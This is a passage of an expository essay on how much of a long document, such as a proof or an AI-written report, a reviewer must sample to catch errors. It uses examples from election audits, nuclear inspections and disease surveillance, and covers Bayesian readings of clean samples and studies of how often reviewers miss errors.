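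Some proposals instead set a higher percentage for closer elections. For a margin of 1.75%, increasing the audit from 3% to 5% raises the chance of detecting an altered result from 43% to only 61%, according to testimony that Aslam and colleagues cite.

Election rules may also let the losing candidate choose some precincts to audit. Similarly, a reviewer might read the most suspicious passages in full and sample the rest. Aslam and colleagues recommend auditing the candidate's choices first, because the random sample then comes from a smaller pool. They do not assume that the candidate's choices include any precincts with errors, so *K* stays the same.

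A reviewer who first reads 12 suspicious segments out of 400 and wants to be able to catch ten errors must then randomly sample 100 of the other 388, for a total of 112. If the 12 suspicions are worthless, the reviewer reads nine more segments than with pure random sampling. That small amount of extra reading is worthwhile because even one good suspicion could save the whole search.

Auditors can usually use a modest sample because one bad precinct can't normally change the result, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. A reviewer who uses the auditors' sample of 103 for a 400-step proof implicitly assumes that a flawed proof has ten wrong steps. If it has only one, the chance of checking that step is about 26%.

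### Nuclear stores and sick animals

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, choose *K* in a similar way. They start from a goal amount based on the *significant quantity*, which is roughly how much material someone would need to make a bomb. *K* is the number of containers someone would have to empty to collect the goal amount.

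The IAEA's inspection manual (1982) gives an example with 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium on average. If the goal amount is 8 kg, a thief has to empty 8/0.375, or about 21.3, containers. The manual's main formula, *N*(1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*K*)), then gives a sample of 48 for a 95% chance of opening an empty one. The IAEA's current glossary (2022) keeps this formula but rounds *K* up to a whole number, here 22, which reduces the sample to 46.

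This formula slightly overestimates the number of containers to inspect. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found an excess of at most three in all the cases that matter for safeguards. The 1982 manual also gives a more accurate formula. Aslam, Popa and Rivest recommended an algebraically identical one for elections 25 years later and added the proof of its accuracy.

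Inspectors don't always aim for a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA glossary lists three common levels, 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require sampling 9, 27 and 82 segments of a 400-segment output with ten errors. A 20% chance may be enough to deter a government that expects repeated inspections and would lose a great deal if caught. An honest mistake in a proof can't be deterred, so a reviewer has less reason to accept such a low chance.

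Choosing *K* is harder when the containers hold different amounts, because a thief can empty fewer by taking the fullest ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* therefore treats both the number of emptied containers and the sample needed to catch the theft as uncertain.

The IAEA manual shows that spreading a theft over several storerooms, so that each loses less than the goal amount, doesn't help the thief. If every storeroom has similar containers and the inspectors open the same fraction *f* of them in each, the chance of missing all the empty ones is at most (1 − *f*)^*K*, however the thief divides them. For three ways of spreading the theft of 1,500 kg of uranium over seven groups of containers, the manual gives the inspectors a chance of missing it between 4.3% and 4.9%, just below the 5% they had planned for.

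This is useful to a reviewer who wants to look at every chapter of a report. If the report has 20 chapters of 20 segments each, the reviewer can read two random segments from each chapter. If the report contains ten errors, this method has at least a 65.1% chance of finding one or more of them, compared with 65.6% for 40 segments drawn at random from the whole report. The chance with two segments per chapter rises to 76% if all ten errors are in the same chapter.

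Vets usually start from a rate of infection, which they call the *design prevalence*. For example, US planning for foreign animal diseases aims for a 95% chance of detection if 2% of farms are infected. According to *Assessing the value of PCR assays in oral fluid samples*, British officials have used the same target in foot-and-mouth outbreaks. Meeting it requires testing about 149 farms if the total number of farms is large and the test is perfect.

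European rules on a dangerous tapeworm use an infection rate of 1%. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* describes a survey with a target population of 380,000 animals, so *K* was 3,800. The binomial and hypergeometric formulas both gave a required sample of only 383, which allows for a test that misses 22% of infections. With a perfect test, 299 animals would have been enough.

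Such a survey is a good way to find out whether the tapeworm is common. But if only one of the 380,000 animals were infected, a sample of 383 would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

### Error rates and error counts

Inspectors of elections, nuclear stores and herds are all willing to miss a problem below some threshold, which may be a rate, such as 1% of animals, or a count, such as 22 containers. The choice between a rate and a count matters a great deal for a reviewer who wants one rule for outputs of all lengths, but little for a single output of known length, since either can be converted into the other.

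The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding an error. The figures for 1% and for ten bad segments come from Rivest. Those for one bad segment are 95% of the output.

| Segments in the output | If 1% are bad | If 10 are bad | If 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 25 | 95 |
| 500 | 225 | 129 | 475 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 | 950 |
| 5,000 | 290 | 1,294 | 4,750 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 | 9,500 |

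For a fixed error rate, the required sample hardly grows once the output is long. In the binomial approximation, the chance of a miss is (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*, which depends only on the error rate *K*/*N* and the number of segments read, *n*. A reviewer who reads 300 segments therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one error in any long output with a 1% error rate.

For a fixed number of errors, the sample needed for a given chance of catching at least one grows in proportion to the output. The chance of missing them all is about (1 − *f*)^*K*, which depends only on the fraction read, *f*, and the number of errors, *K*. A reviewer who reads a tenth of the output has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 29 errors, whether the output has 400 segments or 40,000.

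So checking a fixed number of items limits the error rate likely to go undetected, while checking a fixed fraction limits the number of errors likely to go undetected. Neither is much use against a single error. One error is a lower rate in a longer output, so a fixed number of checks is less likely to find it. A fixed fraction has the same chance of finding it at any length, but that chance is only the fraction itself.

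Los Alamos National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, bases its sample sizes on defect rates when it checks its own nuclear material. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates the samples that give a 95% chance of finding a defective item if 3%, 5% or 10% of items are defective, with the lowest rate used for the most sensitive material. For 400 items, the samples are 88, 55 and 28. For 15,000, they are 99, 59 and 29, and they stay the same up to 10 million. The laboratory checks nearly every item in small inventories, and at the 3% and 5% rates it checks all of them if there are 19 or fewer.

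An error rate also has to be converted to a whole number of bad items, and rounding can produce odd results in short outputs. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) makes software for planning searches for contamination in buildings. Its *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* starts by rounding up. One per cent of 100 segments is one bad segment, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95 segments. One per cent of 101 segments is 1.01, which rounds up to two bad segments, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking only 79. PNNL smooths the sample sizes to avoid such jumps.

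Wendelberger handles a fractional expected number of defects by mixing two cases. For 78 items and a 3% defect rate, the expected number is 2.34, so Wendelberger assumes two defects with probability 66% and three with probability 34%. This gives a sample of 58, while putting 2.34 straight into the formula gives 56. A reviewer of a single document can avoid the issue by choosing *K* directly.

An error rate is more useful for judging a survey than a proof. If 5% of a survey's 400 findings are wrong, checking 55 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For a survey of 40,000 findings with the same error rate, checking 59 is enough. In a 400-step proof, even an error rate of 0.25% means one wrong step, which can invalidate the proof.

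OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it released, or 0.4%. A reader picking manuscripts at random would have had to open 456 to have a 95% chance of opening at least one of those three.

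## What does a sample with no errors in it show about the unread part?

A *clean sample*, meaning one in which the reviewer found no error, is good evidence against widespread errors but very weak evidence against a single one. If a reviewer reads 40 random segments of a 400-segment output and finds no decisive error, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 400 segments contain one. But if the reviewer initially gave the output a 70% chance of being sound and a 30% chance of containing a single error, the clean sample raises the chance that it is sound to only 72.2%.

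The 27 is the largest number of errors that remains reasonably possible, and it depends only on how much the reviewer read. The 72.2% is the probability that there are no errors, and it also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Both figures are based on the assumption that the reviewer recognises every error they read, so any remaining errors are in the 360 unread segments.

### The largest number of errors that could remain

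For each possible *K*, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance that a random sample misses every error. If 27 segments are bad, 5.2% of samples of 40 are clean. If 28 are bad, only 4.7% are. The reviewer rules out every *K* for which a clean sample would have had a chance of 5% or less. The chance of a miss falls as *K* rises, so the values left are 0 to 27. In general, the upper bound is the largest *K* for which

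C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) > 0.05.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses essentially the same bound for a different problem. Lawyers who search a large archive want to know how many relevant documents they missed, so they read a random sample of the documents the search left out.

The bound is reliable whatever the true *K* is. A reviewer who reports "at most 27" after a clean sample is wrong only if *K* is 28 or more, and in that case a clean sample occurs at most 4.7% of the time. The 95% therefore describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular output contains 27 or fewer errors.

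| Segments read, all clean | Most bad segments possible (95% confidence) | Chance that a lone error escaped the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54 | 95% |
| 40 | 27 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 75% |
| 200 | 4 | 50% |
| 300 | 2 | 25% |
| 380 | 0 | 5% |

Doctors use a simpler version, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three from the previous section, solved for the error rate instead of the sample size. For 40 clean segments it gives 7.5%, or 30 segments out of 400. The exact binomial limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is 7.2%, or 28 whole segments. Both are slightly higher than 27 because the formulas don't account for the reviewer never reading a segment twice. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends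 3/*n* for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations with no complications.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one.

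An upper limit is a poor estimate of the risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that the most likely risk is much closer to zero, and suggest 0.4/*n* as a best estimate. For 40 clean segments this gives 1%, or four bad segments out of 400. This kind of estimate helps a hospital compare two procedures, but it is little use to someone checking a proof, because it gives the same four bad steps for every 400-step proof that passes a 40-step check, including those with no errors.

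### Why the bound stays above zero

A 10% sample misses a lone error nine times in ten, so finding no errors in it is no reason to rule out a single error in the unread part. *Certifying* an output means establishing, with a stated high probability, that it contains no decisive error. For an output of 400 segments, this requires reading 380 and finding no such error at the 95% level, or reading all 400 for certainty.

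Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing segments more cleverly doesn't help. Their argument is much like the earlier proof that no rule can guarantee more than *n*/*N*. Any procedure that always certifies a sound output, and certifies a flawed one at most 5% of the time, must read at least 0.95*N* segments of a sound output on average, which is 380 when *N* is 400.

By the same argument, ruling out *m* or more errors requires a sample of at least 0.95*N*/*m*. Simple random reading needs at most about 3*N*/*m*, so no procedure can shrink the sample by much more than a factor of three.

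The bound also holds only if the reviewer draws the segments at random. If the reviewer instead picks the 40 most suspicious segments and finds nothing wrong, all of the other 360 could still contain errors.

Checking several outputs weakens the bound on each. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that ten such bounds are all correct can allow each one only a 0.5% chance of failing, which raises the bound from "at most 27" to "at most 47". If the author rewrites the output after seeing the results, the reviewer needs a fresh sample, because the old one came from a different document.

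### How likely the output is to be sound

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs of 400 segments each, 700 have no errors and 300 have one. A reviewer checks 40 random segments of each output. All 700 error-free outputs pass, and so do about 270 of the 300 flawed ones. Of the 970 that pass, 700 (72.2%) are error-free.

This is an application of *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the probability that the output is sound before the check (the *prior*), and *q* is the chance that a flawed output passes, the probability after a clean sample (the *posterior*) is

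*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With one possible error, a 10% sample moves a prior of 50% to 52.6%, and one of 95% to 95.5%.

Odds are often easier to work with. A clean sample multiplies the odds that the output is sound by 1/*q*, which statisticians call the *Bayes factor*. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace this form of the rule to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. For a single error, the factor is *N*/(*N* − *n*), or 1.11 in the running example. Reading half the output and finding no errors doubles the odds, which raises a 70% probability that the output is sound to 82.4%. Raising it to 95% requires reading 351 segments without finding an error.

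The gain is small because a clean sample was already 97% likely before the check. The other 3% of the time, the reviewer would have found an error, and the probability that the output was sound would have dropped from 70% to zero. Weighted by their chances, the two possible results have to average out to the original 70%, so a result as likely as a clean sample can't raise the probability much.

A clean sample slightly raises the probability that the unread part contains an error, so none of the gain comes from that part. Before the check, the chance that the error existed and lay in the 360 unsampled segments was 30% × 0.9, or 27%. Afterwards it is 27.8%, because the error, if there is one, isn't in the 40 segments already read and so must be in the rest.

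A clean sample is more convincing if flawed outputs usually have many errors. If a flawed output would have ten errors, a clean sample raises the chance that the output is sound from 70% to 87.1%. Suppose instead that the reviewer initially gives one error and ten errors a 15% chance each. After a clean sample, the chance of ten errors falls to 5.8%, but the chance of exactly one rises slightly, to 15.2%. The output is now about 79% likely to be sound, and most of the remaining doubt is about a single error.

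### How adding sound claims weakens a pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study how informative a partial check is when an AI system can lengthen its output but the reviewer can't read any more of it. They call the probability that an output is reliable, given that it passed the check, the *predictive value of pass*. This is the posterior from the formula above, where *q* comes from the hypergeometric formula.

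They prove that this value never rises, and usually falls, as an author adds sound claims while the number of false claims and the number of checks stay the same. The chance that a flawed output passes is a product with one factor for each segment read:

*q* = (1 − *K*/*N*) × (1 − *K*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *K*/(*N* − *n* + 1)).

Adding a sound claim increases *N* by one. This makes every subtracted fraction smaller, so every factor increases, and so does *q*. Sound outputs always pass, whatever their length, so a larger share of the outputs that pass are now flawed. The only exception is an output so short that every possible sample includes a false claim. In that case *q* is zero and a pass is conclusive, and adding sound claims either leaves it conclusive or weakens it.

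If the 400-segment output had another 400 error-free segments and the reviewer still read 40, a clean sample would raise the probability that the output has no critical error from 70% to 71.1%, instead of 72.2%.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on outputs they assembled from FEVEROUS, a public collection of factual claims with evidence from text and tables, where each claim is labeled by whether the evidence supports it. Reliable outputs contained only supported claims, while unreliable ones also contained one, two or five claims that the evidence refuted or didn't settle. The outputs had 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims, and the simulated reviewer checked 3, 5 or 10 of them at random, judging each by its label. For every combination of settings, they built 1,000 outputs of each kind and simulated 20 reviews of each output. They assumed that half of all outputs were reliable. They repeated the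 main test on FEVER, a similar collection that uses only text.

The table gives the results for five checks.

| Claims used | Flawed outputs that pass, 10 claims | Flawed outputs that pass, 80 claims | Value of a pass, 10 claims | Value of a pass, 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS, 2 false | 22.0% | 88.0% | 0.820 | 0.532 |
| FEVEROUS, 5 false | 0.3% | 72.0% | 0.997 | 0.581 |
| FEVER, 2 false | 22.2% | 87.8% | 0.818 | 0.533 |

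With two false claims among 80, a pass raises the probability that the output is reliable only from 50% to 53%. But the share of all outputs that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so someone who looked only at pass rates would think quality had improved.

Checking more claims helps, but slowly. When flawed outputs have five false claims out of 80, going from 3 checks to 10 reduces the share of them that pass from 81.9% to 50.0%. The probability that an output that passes has no false claims rises from 0.550 to 0.667.

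Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how many claims a reviewer must check for a pass to give a certain probability that the output has no false claims. In their example, the output has a 50% prior chance of containing two false claims and otherwise contains none. A probability of 0.8 then takes 5 checks for an output of 10 claims and 40 for an output of 80. A probability of 0.9 takes 7 checks for 10 claims and 53 for 80. By the same calculation, an output of 400 claims would need 200 checks for 0.8 and 267 for 0.9. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that reviewers should either check more claims as outputs get longer or limit the length.

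The close match between the experiments and the formula is to be expected, because the simulated reviewer drew claims at random and never misjudged one, so the claims' wording could not affect the result. As Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, they did not test real AI-written reports or real fact-checkers, and real reports may have errors that occur together or claims that matter more than others.

The effect of length depends on how errors arise. The model keeps the number of false claims and the prior the same at every length, which fits an author who pads a flawed report with true statements. But an author who writes more will usually make more mistakes. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 0.819 to 0.761.

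### Independent errors at a known rate

Suppose that each of an output's 400 segments has a 0.5% chance of being bad, independently of the others. The output then has two bad segments on average, and the chance that all 400 are sound is 0.995^400, or 13.5%. If a reviewer reads 40 segments and finds no errors, that chance rises to 0.995^360, or 16.5%, only because those 40 are now known to be sound. The chance that the other 360 are all sound was 16.5% before the review and has not changed.

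In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved a general version of this for factory inspection. If a process produces defects independently at a known, fixed rate, the number of defects in a random sample of a batch is independent of the number in the remainder. Barnett (1991) gives a derivation in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*. The number of defects in the batch follows a binomial distribution, and the number in the sample, given the number in the batch, follows a hypergeometric one. Multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by the overall probability of the sample result gives a binomial distribution for the remainder, with the same defect rate as before, however many defects the sample contained.

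Mood concluded that, for such a process, it makes no sense to use the sample to decide whether to inspect the rest. A reviewer who finds three errors in the first 40 segments should expect 1.8 errors in the other 360, the same number as after finding none.

Barnett was answering Allison and Ude, who had wrongly concluded that a sample therefore gives no information about the batch. The sample is part of the batch, so each defect in it adds one to the batch's total, and each sound item removes one place where a defect could have been. But Barnett adds that the information disappears if the inspector replaces each defective item with a tested good one. Similarly, if the author correctly fixes every error the reviewer finds, the corrected output has a 16.5% chance of being sound, whether the reviewer found no errors or three.

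Mood's theorem requires a known error rate, which reviewers rarely have. Suppose the output came from one of two AI systems, and the reviewer thinks each equally likely. One makes a decisive error in 0.05% of segments and the other in 2%. Before the check, the chance that the 360 unread segments are all sound is 41.8%. After the reviewer reads 40 segments and finds no errors, the probability that the system with the lower error rate produced the output is 69%, and the chance that the unread segments are all sound rises to 57.4%. In this case, the clean sample is evidence about the unread part because it helps identify which system produced the output.

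### When every number of errors is equally likely

A reviewer who has no idea of the error rate might treat all 401 possible values of *K*, from 0 to 400, as equally likely. After *n* clean readings, the probability that the whole output is sound is then

(*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1),

which is 41/401, or 10.2%, in the running example.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives a short proof of the formula. An entirely sound output always produces a clean sample, so the posterior probability that all *N* segments are sound is the prior probability that they all are, divided by the prior probability that the *n* sampled ones are. The first prior is 1/(*N* + 1) and the second is 1/(*n* + 1), so the posterior is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

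The probability 1/(*n* + 1) can be derived by shuffling the *N* segments together with one marker card and counting every segment after the marker as bad. The marker is equally likely to land in any of the *N* + 1 places, so every value of *K* is equally likely. A sample of *n* segments is clean if the marker comes after all of them, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1) because each of these *n* + 1 cards is equally likely to be last.

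The philosopher C. D. Broad made this result famous. *On the Relation between Induction and Probability (Part I.)* (Broad, 1918) considers someone who draws counters from a bag, finds them all white, and asks whether every counter in the bag is white. Broad was concerned with laws of nature. People can observe only a tiny share of all crows, past, present and future, so the probability that all crows are black would stay close to zero however many black ones they had seen. Zabell found that the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had solved the problem of the counters in 1799.

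A sample with no errors supports a prediction about the next few segments much more strongly than one about the whole unread part. By Broad's formulas, after 40 clean segments the next one drawn is sound with probability 41/42, or 97.6%, however long the output is. The probability that the next ten are all sound is 41/51, or 80.4%, and the probability that all 360 unread segments are sound is 10.2%.

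Broad also worked out what happens when some of the counters are out of reach. Suppose the reviewer draws the 40 segments only from the first half of the output, and the number of errors there gives no information about the number in the second half. The probability that the first 200 segments are all sound is then 41/201. For the other 200 it is still 1/201, as it was before the reviewer read anything. The probability that the whole output is sound is the product of the two, 0.1%, about a hundredth of the figure for a sample from the whole output.

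### Jeffreys's reply

Jeffreys called Broad's result "preposterous". In a recollection that Etz and Wagenmakers quote, he objected that it meant a general rule could never become probable until someone had examined nearly every case. People are reasonably sure of many rules on far less evidence.

Jeffreys and Wrinch traced the problem to the starting assumption. If every value of *K* from 0 to 400 is equally likely, the chance of *K* = 0 is 1/401. The reviewer is therefore 99.75% sure that the output is flawed before reading anything, and expects 200 bad segments. Zabell calls this the assumption's "hidden baggage". Finding no errors in 40 segments multiplies the probability that the output is sound by 41, but that raises it to only about 10%.

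In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), Wrinch and Jeffreys argued against basing all of probability on equally likely alternatives. They solved Broad's problem by giving the general rule a substantial prior probability that stays the same however many cases there are. Jeffreys later proposed several numerical versions. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), one from 1933 gives a probability of one third each to "all", "none" and "no general law". *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes another, which sets aside a chosen share of the probability for "all" and "none" and spreads out the rest.

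The simplest version starts by giving the rule a probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over all possible success rates. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that, in an unlimited population, the rule then has probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, or 97.6% after 40.

Let *w* be the prior probability that a finite output contains no errors, and suppose that if it does contain errors, every number from 1 to *N* is equally likely. A flawed output then yields a clean sample with probability (1 − *f*)/(*n* + 1), which is 2.2% in the running example. A clean sample raises the probability that the output has no errors to 97.9% if *w* is 50%, and to 31.5% if *w* is only 1%. For very long outputs, this probability becomes *w*(*n* + 1)/(*wn* + 1), a formula that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932. For any *w* above zero, it approaches 1 as the reviewer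 reads more.

### Which prior is reasonable?

The table compares the priors discussed so far. The last column applies to both the whole output and the unread part, because if the sample has no errors, the whole output is error-free exactly when the other 360 segments are.

| Belief before reading | Output sound, before | Unread 360 sound, before | Both, after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sound, otherwise 1 error | 70% | 73% | 72.2% |
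| 70% sound, otherwise 10 errors | 70% | 70% | 87.1% |
| 70% sound, otherwise 1 to 400 errors, all equally likely | 70% | 70% | 99.1% |
| Independent errors at a rate of 0.5% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 0 to 400 errors, all equally likely | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.2% |

Zabell describes two responses to Broad's result. One is to accept it, as the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in effect did in 1838 by arguing that no finite experience can make a rule probable for all time. The other, which Zabell prefers, is to change the prior. Giving a rule a prior probability of zero is not neutral, because it amounts to being certain that the rule is false. Broad later gave up the equal-chances assumption too. But the economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1922 that the rule's initial probability then has to come from somewhere other than the cases examined.

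For a proof or report, Jeffreys's side has the stronger argument. Competent authors sometimes produce long outputs with no decisive errors, so a prior of 1 in 401 is far too low. The prior also has the odd consequence that a proof's chance of being sound falls in proportion to its length, whoever wrote it.

But Jeffreys's own prior is also a poor fit because it gives too much weight to flawed outputs with many errors. The first three rows of the table all start at 70% and end anywhere from 72.2% to 99.1%. The difference comes entirely from what the reviewer expects a flawed output to look like. If the other 30% is spread evenly over 1 to 400 errors, a typical flawed output has about 200 bad segments, and almost any sample would expose it. That may be reasonable for crows, if the alternative to a law is that their colour varies freely. But a flawed proof by a competent author is more likely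 to have one or two wrong steps, so the result should be much closer to the first row.

The seemingly cautious assumption that flawed outputs are full of errors makes a clean sample look far too reassuring. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar problem in the case of a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A prior based on expert advice and information about the test gives 5.3%, so the conservative limit made a serious illness look about a third as likely.

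Winkler and colleagues also found that priors meant to express ignorance give very different results when no events have been observed. For the contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, such priors give 95% upper limits on the reaction rate from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge, and a prior centred on the old agent's record gives a limit of 0.11%.

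A reviewer would be helped most by a record of earlier outputs from the same author or AI system that someone has checked in full. The record should show how many outputs were flawed and how many decisive errors each flawed one had, because the number of errors per flawed output determines how strong the evidence from a clean sample is. A reviewer without such a record can still report the Bayes factor for a single error, which is 1.11 when a tenth of the output has been checked, and let readers apply it to their own prior odds.

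## What if the reader opens the right segment and still does not see the error?

The chance of finding a lone error then falls below *n*/*N*, in proportion to how often the reader misses errors. A reader's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the chance that they recognise the error when they read a segment that contains one. If exactly one segment is bad, the detection probability is

*s* × *n*/*N*.

A reader with 60% sensitivity who checks 40 of 400 segments finds the error 6% of the time instead of 10%. The same reader finds it 60% of the time after reading all 400 segments once, so they can't reach a 95% detection probability in a single pass.

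Readers also make the opposite mistake and mark a sound segment as wrong, which is a *false alarm*. Some errors aren't in any single segment, because they are omissions or contradictions between segments.

### Adjusting the earlier figures

When *K* segments are bad, the reader finds a particular error only if the sample includes it (probability *f*) and the reader then recognises it (probability *s*). If we treat the errors as independent, the reader misses all of them with probability (1 − *sf*)^*K*, so the detection probability is about

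1 − (1 − *sf*)^*K*.

For ten errors, a 10% sample and a sensitivity of 60%, this approximation gives a 46.1% chance of finding at least one error. The exact figure is 46.4%, compared with 65.6% for a perfect reader. For a 95% chance, the reader has to check 172 segments instead of the 103 a perfect reader would need.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the reader can miss errors. After finding no errors in 40 of 400 segments, a perfect reader can say with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 400 are bad, but a reader with 60% sensitivity can only say that at most 46 are. If the output has a 70% prior chance of being sound and otherwise has one error, the clean sample raises that chance to 72.2% for the perfect reader and 71.3% for the reader with 60% sensitivity. If the second reader checks all 400 segments and finds nothing, the chance rises to only 85.4%.

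### How often do expert readers miss errors?

Huang and colleagues tested this with PhD-level specialists who checked AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims each specialist judged were hidden test claims with known answers. The false ones were altered sentences from the reports, and the true ones were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

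This figure is overall accuracy, not sensitivity, because some of the test claims were true. However, it does put limits on the sensitivity. There were 143 test claims, of which 120 were false, and 60.8% of 143 is 87 correct answers. If the specialists got all 23 true claims right, they recognised 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they got all the true ones wrong, they recognised 87, or 72.5%. Their sensitivity was therefore somewhere between 53% and 72.5%. (Someone who called every test claim false would have scored 84%.)

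These were hard claims, and the specialists had limited time. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Sensitivity can also fall as the reader gets tired. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that people concentrated well on the first several claims and then did worse as the session went on. Someone who reads 400 segments in one stretch may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in them than someone who reads 40, so the 60% for a full reading may be too optimistic.

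Specialists who grade proofs with the official solution beside them do much better. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematically trained graders marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The work took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review. The graders found at least one wrong step in 158 solutions and passed the other 42.

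In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the solutions and found that five of those 42 were invalid. One of the five claimed that when a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, every cut runs all the way across the large one. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two side by side filling its bottom half is a counterexample, since the vertical cut stops halfway up. The graders had passed this proof even though the whole argument depended on the false claim.

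If the re-examination found everything the graders missed, they caught 158 of 163 invalid solutions, or 97%. Their sensitivity to a single wrong step was probably lower, because a flawed solution had about five steps marked wrong on average, and catching any one of them was enough to reject it.

AI readers vary widely in how often they notice errors. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models and reported the ordinary and harmonic means of each model's success rates on right and wrong steps. From these means we can calculate the two rates, but not which is which. For GPT-4.1 they are 98% and 14%, and because the weaker models accepted nearly every step, the 14% must be its sensitivity, the share of wrong steps it caught. For GPT-5, the best model in the test, they are 94% and 79%. If GPT-5 also leaned towards accepting steps, its sensitivity was 79% and its false-alarm rate about 6%.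 Both models are now well behind the best available.

How a step is presented can also affect whether the reader sees the error. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that AI models often write proofs containing logical errors that the same models reject when shown the faulty inference alone. This is some reason to have a model check steps one at a time, as long as it can still look up what each step refers to.

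A reviewer can estimate their own sensitivity by having a colleague plant known errors in a similar document. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If the reviewer finds 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity still runs from 36% to 81%.

### New segments or second readings?

A reader with time left can open a new segment or reread one that someone has already passed. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the new segment is always the better choice. Reading it catches the error if the error is there and the reader sees it. Rereading an old segment also requires that the first reader missed the error, which can only lower the chance of catching it.

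With a sensitivity of 60%, each new segment adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of finding a lone error. A second reading adds at most 0.06 points if the two readings are independent. Forty readings therefore give a 6% chance if the reader covers 40 different segments, and 4.2% if they read 20 segments twice. Rereading is worthwhile only if it takes less than 40% of the time of a first reading, or if the reader has some reason to suspect the segment.

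Once someone has read every segment, they can raise the chance of finding the error only by rereading. If each reading misses the error independently, *m* full readings find it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. Reaching 95% takes three full readings and a fourth reading of 146 segments, or 1,346 segment readings in all.

Misses on repeated readings are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with a 90% chance of being seen at each reading, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The first reading catches 60% of errors on average. The errors it misses are mostly hard ones, so the second reading catches a smaller share of them. In the worst case, the reader sees the same 60% of errors every time, and rereading finds nothing new.

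| Full readings | Independent misses | Half easy, half hard | Same errors always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 60% |

Many readings can miss the same error, as happened with the Manin constant manuscript mentioned earlier. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves a 1971 conjecture that the Manin constant, a number attached to an elliptic curve, is always 1 or −1. According to Liu, twelve separate rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. Nie and colleagues add that human reviewers had also missed it.

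If each of the twelve rounds had independently had a 60% chance of finding the error, all of them would have missed it about once in 60,000 times. It is much more likely that all of these reviewers were bad at seeing this error. The same reasoning as for clean samples gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the chance of finding it in each round.

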